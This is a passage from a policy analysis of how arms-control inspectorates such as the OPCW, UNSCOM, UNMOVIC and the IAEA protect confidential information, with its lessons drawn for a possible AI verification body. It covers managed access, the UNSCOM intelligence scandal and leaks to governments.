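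The temptation would be greater in AI. Moving from the best-paid inspector's job to the lowest-paid senior post at a leading developer would nearly quadruple a person's income, according to salary ranges given by Andersson Sundén and colleagues. An ordinary salary would therefore be enough to tempt an inspector, without a bribe. AI changes so quickly that many secrets would be out of date before a five-year contract ended, so the danger is mostly in the first months after an inspector leaves.

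An AI inspectorate could pay its former inspectors to stay out of the industry for a while. Based on the smallest gap between those salary ranges, making up the difference would cost at least $370,000 per person for one year and $1.85 million for five. A shorter ban would be cheaper and might cover most of the time the secrets are valuable, but it would still make the job less attractive to people who want to return to research.

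### A hostile government receives a declaration

The thiodiglycol plant's declaration could go to a government that is hostile to the plant's home country and owns a competing manufacturer. The Director-General cannot withhold it on those grounds, and marking it Highly Protected would not keep it from that government. The home country has no right to object.

This is hard on the plant's owner, but an exception for hostile governments would defeat the purpose of the exchange. Countries most need assurance about the neighbours they distrust, and those neighbours often distrust them too. If the Director-General could decide which governments to trust with declarations, the excluded governments would have little reason to keep submitting their own.

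The hostile government would violate Article VII(6) by passing the figures to its manufacturer, and an investigation could hold the government responsible for a breach. But the OPCW would depend heavily on that government's account of who had seen the document. The manufacturer could also use the figures, for example to set its prices, without leaving any sign of where they came from.

The owner's information is therefore safest when it is left out of the declaration. A hostile government receives the declaration and perhaps an edited inspection report, but it has no routine right to see the flow diagram in the plant's locked cabinet.

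## Limiting what inspectors see and take away

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host limit both what inspectors see and what they carry off, which is why the host can keep a flow diagram in a locked cabinet. Under managed access, the host lets the inspectors in but negotiates with them over where they go and what they do, and it may hide things as long as it shows that it complies with the treaty. The most detailed rules are in Part X of the Convention's Verification Annex, which governs challenge inspections, where an accusing country picks the site. The full text is on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, under *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

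### Access without a right to refuse

Some treaties let the host country refuse an inspection, including the 1990 treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which capped tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that a country could turn down a challenge inspection under that treaty if it gave "all reasonable assurance" that the area held none of the equipment it limited. Escorts could also close off "sensitive points" and any container less than two metres across. The size rule did little to weaken inspections, because a tank doesn't fit in a container that small. Chemical weapons inspectors can't rule out small containers in this way, because a nerve agent fits in a bottle.

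The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the host no right to refuse an inspection. Unless the Executive Council stops the inspection, the host must provide access within the area the accusing state named, and it must allow "the greatest degree of access" that its constitutional rules on property and searches permit. It may take measures to protect national security, but not to conceal a violation. It may also give less than full access to a place, but it must then make every reasonable effort to clear up the suspicion by other means.

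The treaty could have been weaker. In 1991 Greco saw growing support in the US administration for a limited right of refusal. Australia, Britain, Japan and the United States had also jointly proposed that no inspection perimeter should be final without the host's approval. Under the treaty's compromise, a host that dislikes the requested perimeter may propose a wider one, which stands if 72 hours of talks at the site bring no agreement. But the host's perimeter must enclose the whole area that the accuser requested, and the host must still give the inspectors access inside that area.

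These talks take time that a violator could use. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the team reaches the country, and access can begin as late as 108 hours after the team arrives, which adds up to five days. Meanwhile, inspectors monitor the exits and may look into departing vehicles, again on managed access terms, but they may not search people leaving on foot or in their own cars. Declared factories get less time, because inspectors must reach the perimeter within 24 hours and the briefing can then delay them by three hours at most.

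### What the host may cover

Paragraph 48 of Part X gives an open-ended list of measures that a host may take. Before inspectors enter an office, staff can clear away sensitive papers, log off the computers and turn off instruments that display data. They can cover equipment, stores and displays. The host can restrict sample analysis to the presence or absence of chemicals on the treaty's three lists, or of their breakdown products. It can ask the inspectors to choose a number or percentage of buildings, or of rooms within a building, and open only those. In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

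The restriction on samples is probably the most useful of these to a chemical company, because the test can still detect mustard gas without revealing the company's catalyst. But the ban also covers chemicals that are not on the lists, so a test confined to the lists could miss a new agent.

After covering something, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that the hidden object or room has nothing to do with the suspicion. The host might let inspectors look into a room from the doorway, or lift part of the shroud and decide how much to lift. Greco notes that under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, a host could also have a covered object measured or weighed so that inspectors could rule out a banned missile without learning what the object was.

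At any stage of the visit, the inspectors must also consider the host's proposals for protecting sensitive things. Wherever possible, they must start with the least intrusive methods they find acceptable.

### Facility agreements and locked cabinets

In the Convention's first 25 years, no State Party requested a challenge inspection. Routine inspections matter more for most companies, and the two sides can do much of the bargaining over them in advance, in a facility agreement. Paragraph 16 of the Confidentiality Annex requires the agreement to specify which areas inspectors may enter and how far their work there extends. The agreement must also cover sampling and analysis, access to records, the storage of confidential information on site, and the use of instruments, including any that monitor the plant continuously. If the same site later faces a challenge inspection, inspectors can work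 unimpeded within the limits of the agreement, and managed access applies to anything beyond them. Before the Convention took effect, Australia gave these agreements force in national law by requiring inspection plans and the conduct of inspections to be consistent with them (Australian Government, 1994).

According to Greco, the chemical industry strongly supported facility agreements because each one could take account of a plant's peculiarities. But negotiating so many was costly. Sweden proposed dropping them and spreading inspections over more of the industry. It said in its paper that this would also free the Secretariat from having to store detailed descriptions of individual plants. A facility agreement is meant to protect a plant's secrets but can itself reveal a good deal about the plant, and the OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality lists these agreements among its examples of Protected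 information.

Storing photographs and plans at the plant avoids part of this problem. A team that arrives years later can compare the old plan with the building, even though the OPCW has never held a copy. Greco describes a similar arrangement for nuclear inspections, in which inspectors examine information on the inspected country's premises. The OPCW wants storage at a plant to meet the Secretariat's own minimum standards as far as practicable.

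The obvious weakness is that the evidence stays with the party under inspection. The Annex provides for keeping such papers "under lock and key" but does not specify who holds the key. If inspectors suspected that someone had swapped the plan since the last visit, they would have no copy in The Hague to check it against. A seal that only the OPCW could replace would deal with most of that risk.

### Clothes, instruments and samples

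The OPCW's Policy provides for cleaning equipment, changing clothes before or after a particular task, and leaving personal belongings outside a sensitive area, so that inspectors don't accidentally carry information out of a plant. If an instrument has picked up something confidential, inspectors can leave the affected part behind or send the instrument to the Secretariat under joint seal for decontamination, which a representative of the host may watch. They leave the whole instrument at the site only after exploring every other option. Hosts may not abuse these procedures or use them to delay the inspection. Otherwise, a reluctant host could make inspections very expensive by demanding a new set of instruments each time.

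The main safeguard for written and recorded information is that the inspectors give the host a list and copies of what they have gathered. Under the Policy, anything left out of that set is presumed irrelevant to the inspection. The inspectors may not take anything the host considers confidential off the site unless the host has received a copy or consents. The host therefore knows what information has left the site, except for what the inspectors remember.

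Samples are harder to control because a laboratory can always run another test and learn more than the inspection requires. The Policy requires the OPCW's procedures for off-site analysis to address this risk. The Secretariat must also be able to account for each sample and tell the host when a laboratory has destroyed or returned it. Limiting the analysis to listed chemicals controls what the laboratory reports, but the sample still contains the rest of the information until it is destroyed.

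### What the trial inspections found

Governments tested many of these ideas on their own sites before the treaty existed. Ross, Sams and Wright (1991), in *Implementation of a Treaty Banning Chemical Weapons*, analysed more than 40 such national trial inspections for the US arms control agency. The bulletin edited by Meselson and Perry Robinson records that Iran held its trial at a pesticide plant, while France chose an army ammunition depot that it described as "not particularly sensitive" and concluded that it needed to do more trials. Canada used a Merck Frosst pharmaceutical site in Quebec to examine whether inspectors could verify compliance by following the company's records, and how this would affect confidential business information.

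The British trials are more informative about secrecy because Britain held them at sites with many secrets. The government told Parliament that it wanted to test whether it could demonstrate compliance while protecting national security, particularly at sensitive sites (Hansard, 1990). In *Inspections on Request*, Cooper (1990), technical adviser to the British delegation at the negotiations, describes lessons from six of these practice challenge inspections.

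In the early trials, the hosts tried to protect everything and granted access only a little at a time. This frustrated the inspectors, especially when they had struggled to get into a building and found it empty. They grew more suspicious and demanded more access, so the hosts' approach made the inspections more intrusive.

The British responded by devising random selective access. At an air force station that stored nuclear weapons, the hosts let the inspectors pick 20% of the visible bunkers. The inspectors waited while staff masked sensitive features inside the chosen bunkers. Staff went through checks on their way in and out to show that they were removing nothing. The inspectors then entered the bunkers, some of which contained nuclear weapons, without learning what the station held as a whole.

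The second site designed and made components for nuclear weapons. The hosts divided one especially sensitive building into about forty zones, whose edges did not always follow the walls, and let the inspectors choose up to 20% of them to inspect. They shrouded the sensitive items in each zone and treated every covered object or area as too small to contain anything relevant to the treaty. They divided the most sensitive zones into sub-zones and let the inspectors choose among those too. Although the inspectors included a nuclear scientist, they could not work out the building's purpose or how much material its staff handled.

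Cooper argues that the inspectors' free choice of zones practically ruled out chemical weapons in any of them, because the hosts could not have predicted it. But if a violator keeps everything in one zone out of forty, inspectors who pick eight at random have only a 20% chance of entering it. Their chance of entering at least one of the violator's zones rises to 36% if there are two, 69% if there are five and 92% if there are ten. Random selection is therefore likely to find a stockpile spread through a site but unlikely to find a single laboratory. Sub-zones reduce the inspectors' chances further. A 20% risk of exposure may still deter a government with a lot to lose, but that's a weaker claim than Cooper's.

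The trials also provide more evidence about protecting secrets than about detecting cheating. Cooper does not report that anyone planted a mock weapon for the inspectors to find. Ross and colleagues note that every trial used only citizens of the country that ran it, and that an international team would need interpreters and more detailed procedures. Such a team might also include people whose governments wanted the secrets, so the host would have reason to be more guarded than the British were with each other.

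Several of the trial reports that Greco reviewed support Cooper's view that goodwill is important. They found that a cooperative climate was fundamental to solving confidentiality problems quickly. East Germany proposed inspecting in steps, with inspectors moving to a more intrusive step only if the results of the last one warranted it, and the United States tried this twice. Cooper advises hosts to decide in advance the least they have to hide at each sensitive site. They can then open with a restrictive offer and relax it towards that limit. Cooper adds that hosts easily overlook the need to control what their own staff say to the inspectors.

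### Checking centrifuges without learning the design

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem before the chemical negotiators did. A gas centrifuge spins uranium in gaseous form to separate out the isotope that reactors and bombs need. Operators connect centrifuges into groups called cascades, and inspectors want to see these because a plant built to make reactor fuel could also make bomb material. But the design of the machines is a commercial secret that could also help another country build a bomb, so a leak through an inspector might cause the proliferation that inspections exist to prevent.

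*The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) recounts how disagreements over access to sensitive areas, among other issues, delayed a common approach to inspecting gas centrifuge enrichment plants for more than a decade. In November 1980, six holders of the technology began working on the problem with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites worldwide, and its European counterpart, Euratom. Two and a half years later they settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access" to the cascade areas, according to *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984). Unannounced visits make it hard for an operator to disguise a forbidden arrangement beforehand, and capping the number of visits limits how much inspectors can learn.

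The compromise makes sense because the design secrets and the evidence of weapons work are mostly in different places. The valuable parts of a centrifuge, such as the rotor and bearings, are inside its casing. Signs that a plant is making bomb material are more likely to be outside, in how the pipes connect the centrifuges and how enriched the gas in those pipes is. Inspectors can check both without opening a centrifuge.

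Even Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, close partners in a joint enrichment programme, found this hard to agree on. Walker's documents show that by late 1981 the British and the West Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own deal for the plant at Almelo. Walker thinks the partnership can be blamed for delays, but finds a stronger case that it did more good than a quicker Dutch agreement would have.

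### Why two industries reacted differently

Chemical companies took part in the treaty negotiations from 1986, according to NACWC's *Genesis and Historical Development*. Greco writes that the main Western industry associations supported the treaty in principle but insisted on proper protection for business information. They met the negotiators regularly in Geneva, and in June 1991 they submitted joint proposals on how to verify that factories were not making weapons. The associations did not get everything they asked for. The European association wanted a proposed type of extra inspection to cover only the list of the most dangerous chemicals, but most Western governments wanted it to cover more.

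The companies had several reasons to cooperate. Negotiators had already agreed that the ban would have international verification, so industry could influence the inspections but was unlikely to avoid them. Many companies were used to health and environmental inspections of their plants. The industry's reputation was also at stake. The same bulletin reports that in August 1990 West Germany was investigating 59 companies over alleged offences in supplying military equipment to Iraq, much of it related to chemical weapons. An honest manufacturer could benefit from a credible way to show that it was not involved in such trade. The bulletin also records a Soviet suggestion of extra export restrictions against countries that did not join the ban, which would have given exporters a reason to want their governments to join.

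The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and in the 1990s governments began drafting a protocol to add declarations and visits. Biotechnology and drug companies, by contrast, had little to lose if the protocol failed, because they already operated under a ban without inspections. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its chief negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would put national security and confidential business information at risk without doing much to verify compliance.

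The draft's confidentiality rules were at least as strict as the chemical treaty's. Pearson and Sims (2000), in *Article IV*, compared a version from early 2000 with the chemical treaty and found their rules broadly alike. Some of the draft's rules were stricter. A government could have vetoed an employee's clearance to see information about its territory, whereas the chemical treaty gives it only 30 days' notice. Secrecy agreements would have bound employees indefinitely after they left, compared with five years under the chemical treaty. The secretariat would have had to keep records for ten years of who had opened confidential files.

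The supporters' best reply to the American rejection is that the protocol asked companies to accept much the same safeguards that the chemical industry had already accepted. Pearson and Sims had made this comparison more than a year before the rejection. If anything, they worried that the extra restrictions might hinder the new organisation, though they judged the overall balance workable.

That answers the fear that inspectors would handle files carelessly, but it does less for a company that feared the inspection itself. A biotechnology company's most valuable possession may be a living strain, which an inspector could carry away on a swab. A rival who obtained the strain could grow it instead of having to work out the process from clues. Inspectors could test only for listed germs, as chemical inspectors can for listed chemicals, but they might then miss an unlisted, engineered microbe.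 The British hosts' argument that a covered object was too small to matter would not work either, since a vial of seed culture is enough to start production.

### When the secret is the evidence

Managed access works only if the host can separate the sensitive feature from the evidence of compliance. At the British bunkers, the hosts could hide details of the nuclear weapons because the inspectors only needed to know that the payloads were not chemical. Cooper notes that this would have been rather simple to show with portable instruments, which the inspectors did not yet have.

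Verifying that a country has dismantled a nuclear warhead is much harder. Measurements that could prove an object is a genuine warhead may also reveal how it works. In a paper for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) Review Conference, Britain concluded that verification without compromising the design "has many challenges". In 2007 it began working with Norway on an information barrier, a device that keeps the sensitive measurements from the inspectors, according to a later paper for the conference (2010). A similar difficulty could arise with AI, because inspectors would need a model's weights to test it, and those weights are also what a thief would want.

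A single site can have some secrets that inspectors need to see and others that they don't. At the thiodiglycol plant, the owner can shroud an unrelated production line and limit what a laboratory looks for in a sample, and the inspectors lose little. But the inspectors need the figure for production capacity, which a competitor also wants, so the owner has to hand it over and rely on classification, need-to-know restrictions and, if those fail, whatever compensation the rules allow.

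## Leaks to national intelligence services

A company that lets inspectors in worries mainly about leaks to its competitors. Its government also has to worry about leaks to foreign intelligence services, which could use inspection data to choose bombing targets or undermine the government.

Inspection data can reach an intelligence service by four routes. The first is **divided loyalty**, where an inspector secretly serves a national government or tells it everything after going home. The second is **dependence**. An inspectorate that needs a government's equipment or analysts has to let that government handle the data, and may never know what it keeps. The third is **misuse**, where a government receives information lawfully and then uses it for something the treaty doesn't allow. The fourth is **theft** by outsiders who hack into the inspectorate's computers or break into its offices.

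Proof of such leaks is scarce because intelligence services rarely confirm what they do. The main exception is Iraq in the 1990s, about which American officials eventually admitted a good deal.

### How UNSCOM came to rely on governments

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Rolf Ekeus, a Swedish diplomat, headed UNSCOM until 1997, when Richard Butler, an Australian, succeeded him.

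Iraq cheated from the start, and for four years it denied having any biological weapons programme. UNSCOM therefore needed better information than Iraq would give it, and the Security Council had told all UN members to help. Butler said in a 1999 Frontline interview, *richard butler*, that 40 or 50 countries did. National governments lent UNSCOM most of its staff and paid their salaries. Many came from defence or intelligence agencies because, as Butler pointed out, health ministries don't employ weapons experts.

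The United States supplied photographs from its U-2 spy planes, but the UN had nobody trained to read them. In Frontline's *What UNSCOM Achieved*, Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer, describes joining UNSCOM in September 1991 to help build an analysis unit. When the Americans would not give him enough time with their photo interpreters, UNSCOM began taking the film to Israel in July 1995. The US government approved each request in writing. Ritter says the inspections would have run out of useful information by the end of 1995 without Israel's help.

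The arrangement may have been necessary, but it meant that Israel, one of Iraq's enemies, was studying aerial photographs of Iraq for UNSCOM, a UN body. Both Israel and UNSCOM wanted to keep this secret.

*US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) reported that Ekeus told the Boston Globe that inspectors signed a contract never to reveal what they found to their governments or the public. Butler, who headed UNSCOM, described the promise more narrowly, as one not to divulge information to unauthorised recipients while working for UNSCOM. He said that UNSCOM had leaked less than most of the governments that sent it experts, but that "of course" those experts would have briefed their governments once they went home.

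### The radio intercepts

In 1996 UNSCOM began collecting intelligence itself. Ritter had asked Israel for commercial scanners and recorders that inspectors could carry around Iraq, and Ekeus approved their use. Inspectors recorded the coded radio traffic of Iraq's security forces and delivered the recordings by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. These details come from a Washington Post article of 8 January 1999, which Klevnas reproduces in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* Some messages were warnings to weapons sites that inspectors were on their way. Decoding took too long for the inspectors to act on those warnings, but they learned how Iraq hid things.

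The forces that hid the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and they used the same encrypted frequencies for both jobs. Anyone who listened in for evidence of weapons would also learn about his security. Ekeus told members of the Security Council about this in early 1997. Ritter said his team would "dump" anything about Hussein's personal safety. But the team could dump only its own copy, and the foreign analysts who decoded the recordings had already seen the contents.

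By the end of 1997, UNSCOM's leaders were worried about the inspectors who, Time reports, carried the scanners in backpacks. The United States took over in March 1998 and had automatic monitors installed that relayed the traffic by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. It let only Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, see the results. The NSA returned partial transcripts, whereas Israel had supplied complete ones. Some UNSCOM officials became so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to visit NSA headquarters and look at the raw material.

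American officials confirmed the monitoring in January 1999. They said they had given UNSCOM everything relevant to its work and kept the rest, including material that might help destabilise Hussein's government, though they added that this material had been of little use for that. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that the officials called the extra information a by-product of the inspectors' mission and blamed Iraq for giving the same units both jobs.

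It is therefore well established that a national government gathered intelligence through a UN inspection operation and kept part of it for itself. People still dispute whether that was the purpose. Ritter said the Americans had "bullied their way in" and had not given UNSCOM a single briefing on the results by the time he resigned in August 1998. American officials replied that they had cut off only Ritter, whom they considered a security problem. Butler said it was completely false that he had handed the operation to the Americans, but he soon conceded that someone might have secretly passed UNSCOM's information to the United States (Riley, 1999, *Now Butler Admits UN May Have Fed Iraqi Secrets to US*). The Americans' motive would have made little difference to the Iraqis, because Washington had the intercepts either way.

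### Hidden antennas and other allegations

On 2 March 1999, the Washington Post published a more serious report, though the evidence for it is weaker. Citing unnamed American officials, it said that US technicians had hidden antennas in equipment that sent pictures from UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi sites to its Baghdad headquarters. The antennas picked up microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer stresses in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that, unlike the radio intercepts, the antennas were unknown to UNSCOM and collected information unrelated to banned weapons.

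CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* adds the Post's claim that at least two of the technicians who ran the cameras worked for the CIA. The White House would not discuss whether it had kept information from UNSCOM, and said everything the United States did was to support the commission. Ekeus, Butler and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan all denied knowing of such an operation. "I can't know what I don't know," Butler told Frontline. His answer was fair, but it also shows that an inspectorate can promise its host little if it can't take apart the equipment governments lend it.

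The evidence for other claims is weaker. According to early press reports, the intelligence helped the United States choose targets for its airstrikes on Iraq in December 1998. Lynch considered this unclear, although the bombs hit several organisations the inspectors had been studying, as well as the home of the man who ran Iraq's concealment effort. Butler doubted the reports because the Pentagon had so many other sources. Ritter claimed in a book that nine CIA officials were in Iraq with an inspection team during an attempted coup in June 1996 and might have organised it. According to CBS News, Ritter did not offer proof of everything in the book.

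Åke Sellström, a Swedish former inspector, suspected some of his colleagues. According to the NZ Herald, he told Swedish television that one made too many copies of documents and that others visited their embassies at night, which they weren't really allowed to do. Those are reasons to investigate, but they don't show that anyone passed on a secret.

Ekeus seems to have become more critical over time. In January 1999 he insisted that UN inspectors, not the United States, had run the radio operation. Dagbladet's *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq* (2002) reports him saying that the Americans used UNSCOM for espionage, and that every permanent member of the Security Council except China had pressured the inspectors. Iraq's foreign minister sent this version of his remarks to the UN, and Iraq had an obvious interest in publicising it. The accusation still matters more than it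 would coming from Iraq, because Ekeus was UNSCOM's first chairman.

### What the scandal cost

Iraq had stopped the inspections before the press reports appeared. It banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring at the end of October, and the remaining staff left just before the December airstrikes. But the reports made it much harder to send inspectors back. Crossette (1999), in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*, reported that UN officials and diplomats doubted the inspection system would survive, and that some feared for other UN disarmament work. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* said the reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. In February 1999 Butler announced that he would not seek another term, and Russia wanted to abolish UNSCOM.

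In December 1999 the Security Council replaced the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Iraq did not let the new inspectors in until November 2002. By then it had gone almost four years without UN weapons inspections of this kind.

Nobody can say how much of that gap the spying caused. Iraq also objected to the economic sanctions, which Washington had said it would keep until Hussein was gone, whether or not Iraq disarmed. Ritter, who had good reason to emphasise the spying, blamed Iraq, the Security Council, Butler and the American government for UNSCOM's end. The scandal certainly gave Iraq a good argument for a refusal it might have made anyway.

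### What UNMOVIC changed

In March 1999, a UN panel recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible. When Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, took charge of UNMOVIC, he adopted this approach in its organisational plan of April 2000 (United Nations, 2000). The UN would employ and pay most staff, who could not take instructions from any government. Extra experts for particular missions would come from a list of people UNMOVIC had trained and would also get UN contracts. A government could still lend an expert free of charge, but only in special circumstances and with Blix's express approval.

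Governments could pass intelligence to UNMOVIC only through Blix or one small office. The head of that office would assess each item critically and share anything sensitive only with Blix and the people he named. The plan also specified that "the flow of intelligence must be one-way only", from governments to inspectors. Blix also moved the inspectors' staging post to Cyprus. UNSCOM's teams had received briefings at an American base in Bahrain before they entered Iraq and had returned there for debriefings.

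Ekeus doubted that UNMOVIC would be more of a UN body than UNSCOM. In Arms Control Today's *Shifting Priorities*, he pointed out that UNSCOM's borrowed staff had signed contracts with the same obligations as other UN field staff, and that Iraqi oil money would pay for both organisations. He was right about the contracts, but he gave too little weight to the experts' careers. An expert on loan expects to return to the government that pays their salary and decides their next promotion, while a UN employee may well go home too but has no employer there expecting a report.

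The plan did less to reduce UNMOVIC's dependence on governments. UNMOVIC was to get its equipment in cooperation with UN purchasing units and governments, so a government could still supply a device with something hidden inside. UNMOVIC started buying satellite images from commercial companies, which UNSCOM could not do in the 1990s, but it also kept using government images.

### Can intelligence flow only one way?

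An inspectorate that accepts intelligence from governments but gives none back has an appealing answer to accusations of spying. The host can treat its inspectors as working only for the UN, and governments gain less by trying to influence them. Blix also wanted several sources for each subject, because intelligence contains a lot of disinformation. International Information Programs quotes him as saying that governments will not share their best information with an organisation that handles it insecurely.

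The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research organisation, called it a mistake to stop inspection information from flowing back to governments. Suppose a defector tells a government about a hidden laboratory, but inspectors find a bakery there. If the government hears about this, it can stop trusting the defector and send the inspectors better information. Otherwise, it may keep passing on the defector's stories. The institute also gave the example of smuggled equipment. Inspectors who find a suspicious machine need to ask the country that made it who bought it, and that country may want to prosecute the exporter. The institute wanted a controlled procedure for such exchanges and opposed using inspections for missions outside their mandate.

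Its case is strong on efficiency but weaker on safety. A government considering an attack benefits from learning that a suspected bunker is empty, because it can bomb something else. Confirming that a defector was right about one building also makes the defector's other claims more valuable. The inspectors may only want to improve the next tip, but they can't control what else the supplier does with the answer.

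Inspectors reveal some information to the governments that supply them with intelligence, even if they refuse to trade. When inspectors ask about a tip, they show what they don't know, and UNMOVIC's plan expressly allowed them to ask for clarification and to indicate what would interest them. A government that names a site can watch by satellite to see whether they go there. The inspectors' findings also reach the Security Council, where several of the governments with the best intelligence have permanent seats. But a report to the Council arrives later than a private briefing would, leaves out much of the detail, and also goes to the supplier's rivals. The one-way rule can therefore prevent private deals, although it can't stop suppliers from learning some things.

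A rule that intelligence may pass only from governments to inspectors would not have prevented the American takeover of the radio intercepts. The United States collected the traffic itself and passed selected parts to UNSCOM, which the rule would have allowed. To avoid the problem, UNSCOM would have needed to control the equipment and decode the traffic itself, or do without the intercepts.

UNMOVIC's record provides little evidence about whether inspection data can be kept from national intelligence services, because its inspectors worked in Iraq for less than four months before withdrawing in March 2003, two days before the invasion began.

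### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

The IAEA had long relied on career staff rather than borrowed experts, but it has still faced similar accusations. In early November 2026, Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, accused the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, of passing sensitive information to Iran's enemies. Anadolu's *İran* reports that he was responding to President Trump's threat to attack an Iranian site known as Pickaxe Mountain. Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) also reports the accusation.

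This remains an allegation by one side in a bitter dispute. The Israeli and American bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 does not show that inspectors supplied the targets, since both countries have satellites and spies, and the locations of Iran's main enrichment plants were public. Iran has also had leaks of its own. The speaker of its parliament said that the supreme leader had ordered an overhaul of the intelligence system after incidents exposed major gaps, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's supreme leader Khamenei orders intelligence overhaul*.

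Iran has better evidence for a narrower complaint, that IAEA reports repeatedly reach Western media before their official release. Its foreign ministry spokesman made this complaint, called the leaks intentional, and blamed American and European pressure, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026). Two days earlier, the Associated Press had quoted a confidential IAEA report on the day the agency circulated it to member governments. The quotation proves only that someone showed the report to a journalist. That person could have worked for the agency or for any government that received the report.

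For military secrets, lawful sharing may matter more than leaks. The United States and Israel both belong to the IAEA, so they can legally receive the reports it sends to members. An accurate account of which Iranian equipment survived an attack could help them plan the next one. Better discipline among inspectors would not solve this, because members need some of the same facts to judge whether Iran is complying.

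Iran and the agency had not resolved their dispute over inspections by December 2026. In August, Eslami said the agency could not inspect the damaged sites until a protocol for wartime inspections was approved, according to PressTV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that in November Iran told the agency monitoring talks could not resume while Trump was threatening further attacks. At the end of that month, Iran was still rejecting the agency's demands and wanted the strikes condemned, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026). Iran's stated objection is therefore mainly to the danger of attack. But a country that expects more bombing has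 good reason to fear accurate inspection reports, and the accusations of leaking also help it justify keeping inspectors out.

### Two incidents at the OPCW in 2018

In April 2018 Russia, an OPCW member, disclosed part of a confidential laboratory report when its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, quoted from it publicly. The report concerned the nerve agent poisoning of the former Russian double agent Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury that March. Britain had asked the OPCW to investigate, and the laboratory, in Spiez, Switzerland, was among those that analysed the samples.

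Lavrov emphasised that the laboratory had found a chemical linked to BZ, an incapacitating agent that he associated with Western armies. The OPCW replied that its staff had put the chemical into a control sample to check the laboratory's work. Someone who quotes selectively from a secret document has an advantage, because the organisation can correct the record only by disclosing more of its procedures.

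Russia used the report publicly, but it is unclear how it got the report. *Denying the Obvious*, an account of the information war over chemical weapons investigations, reports that Russia obtained a copy secretly and that Russian agents spied on the laboratory. If so, Russia stole the report and then used it publicly. An insider at the laboratory or the OPCW could also have supplied it. Either way, Russia is a State Party, so it had already accepted the duty to protect information it received from the OPCW in confidence. It could not claim that the treaty authorised it to publish a stolen document.

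Also in April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian officers trying to get into the OPCW's wifi from a car parked near its headquarters, and expelled them. Russia denied wrongdoing. The Dutch stopped the operation the day before Lavrov spoke, so this attempt is unlikely to have been his source. But it shows why an agreement among governments can't replace computer security, since the country accused of the intrusion had signed it.

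Fernando Arias, who became Director-General that July, later told the Executive Council that he did not think the Secretariat should argue publicly with States Parties. *Denying the Obvious* says this apparently referred to Lavrov and the Spiez report. The OPCW needs its members' cooperation for inspections, which gave Arias a practical reason for restraint. But a powerful government may conclude from such restraint that it can misuse confidential material without serious consequences.

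### The break-in of 2021

In December 2021, the day after the OPCW's annual Conference ended, more than 40 people stormed its headquarters during a demonstration. They damaged the building, frightened the staff and slightly injured a security officer. The intruders got into the secure area, but States Parties' confidential information "remained protected", according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2022).

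The Director-General described the intruders as seeking media attention for political claims and did not accuse any intelligence service of involvement. The incident is still relevant to espionage because a trained burglar could use the same weak points more quietly. The OPCW set aside €810,000 to start reinforcing those weak points and told member governments that further measures would need more money, so the physical security required by a confidentiality policy depends on their funding.

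### Which routes rules can close

Confidentiality rules are most effective against divided loyalty. A treaty can require the inspectorate to hire and pay its own staff, forbid them to take instructions from governments, and limit each person's access to what the job requires. The OPCW already does much of this through its staff duties. These measures can end the open practice of borrowing intelligence officers, and access records make secret copying riskier, but inspectors can still take home what they remember.

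Confidentiality rules are less effective against misuse. A rule can forbid a government from giving inspection data to its air force, but governments seldom let outsiders check their military files. The inspectorate can protect the data more reliably by limiting what it puts in a report that every member will receive. For instance, it could report that a site complies without describing the building's layout. This makes the report safer but leaves other governments with less evidence that the conclusion is right.

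Confidentiality rules help against theft mainly by limiting how much there is to steal and requiring the organisation to maintain its security. Whether an intruder succeeds depends more on the quality of the computer systems, the building and the guards. This limitation is much more serious for model weights than for a production figure, because a thief needs only one complete copy.

Dependence on governments for equipment or analysts is the hardest problem to solve with confidentiality rules, because the supplying government may have the data before the rules apply. The inspectorate has to own its instruments, examine them for hidden parts and employ people who can interpret the results. Using suppliers from several countries makes it harder for one government to distort the findings but lets more governments see the data.

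An AI verification body would find it especially difficult to prevent leaks to national intelligence services, because a few countries have most of the specialised chips that leading models run on and most of the experts who can test them. If the body proposed to test a Chinese model on computers operated by an American company, or the reverse, the inspected country would have reason to refuse even if it trusted the inspectors to keep their promises of secrecy, because the operator could pass information to its own government.

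## How a suspected breach is investigated

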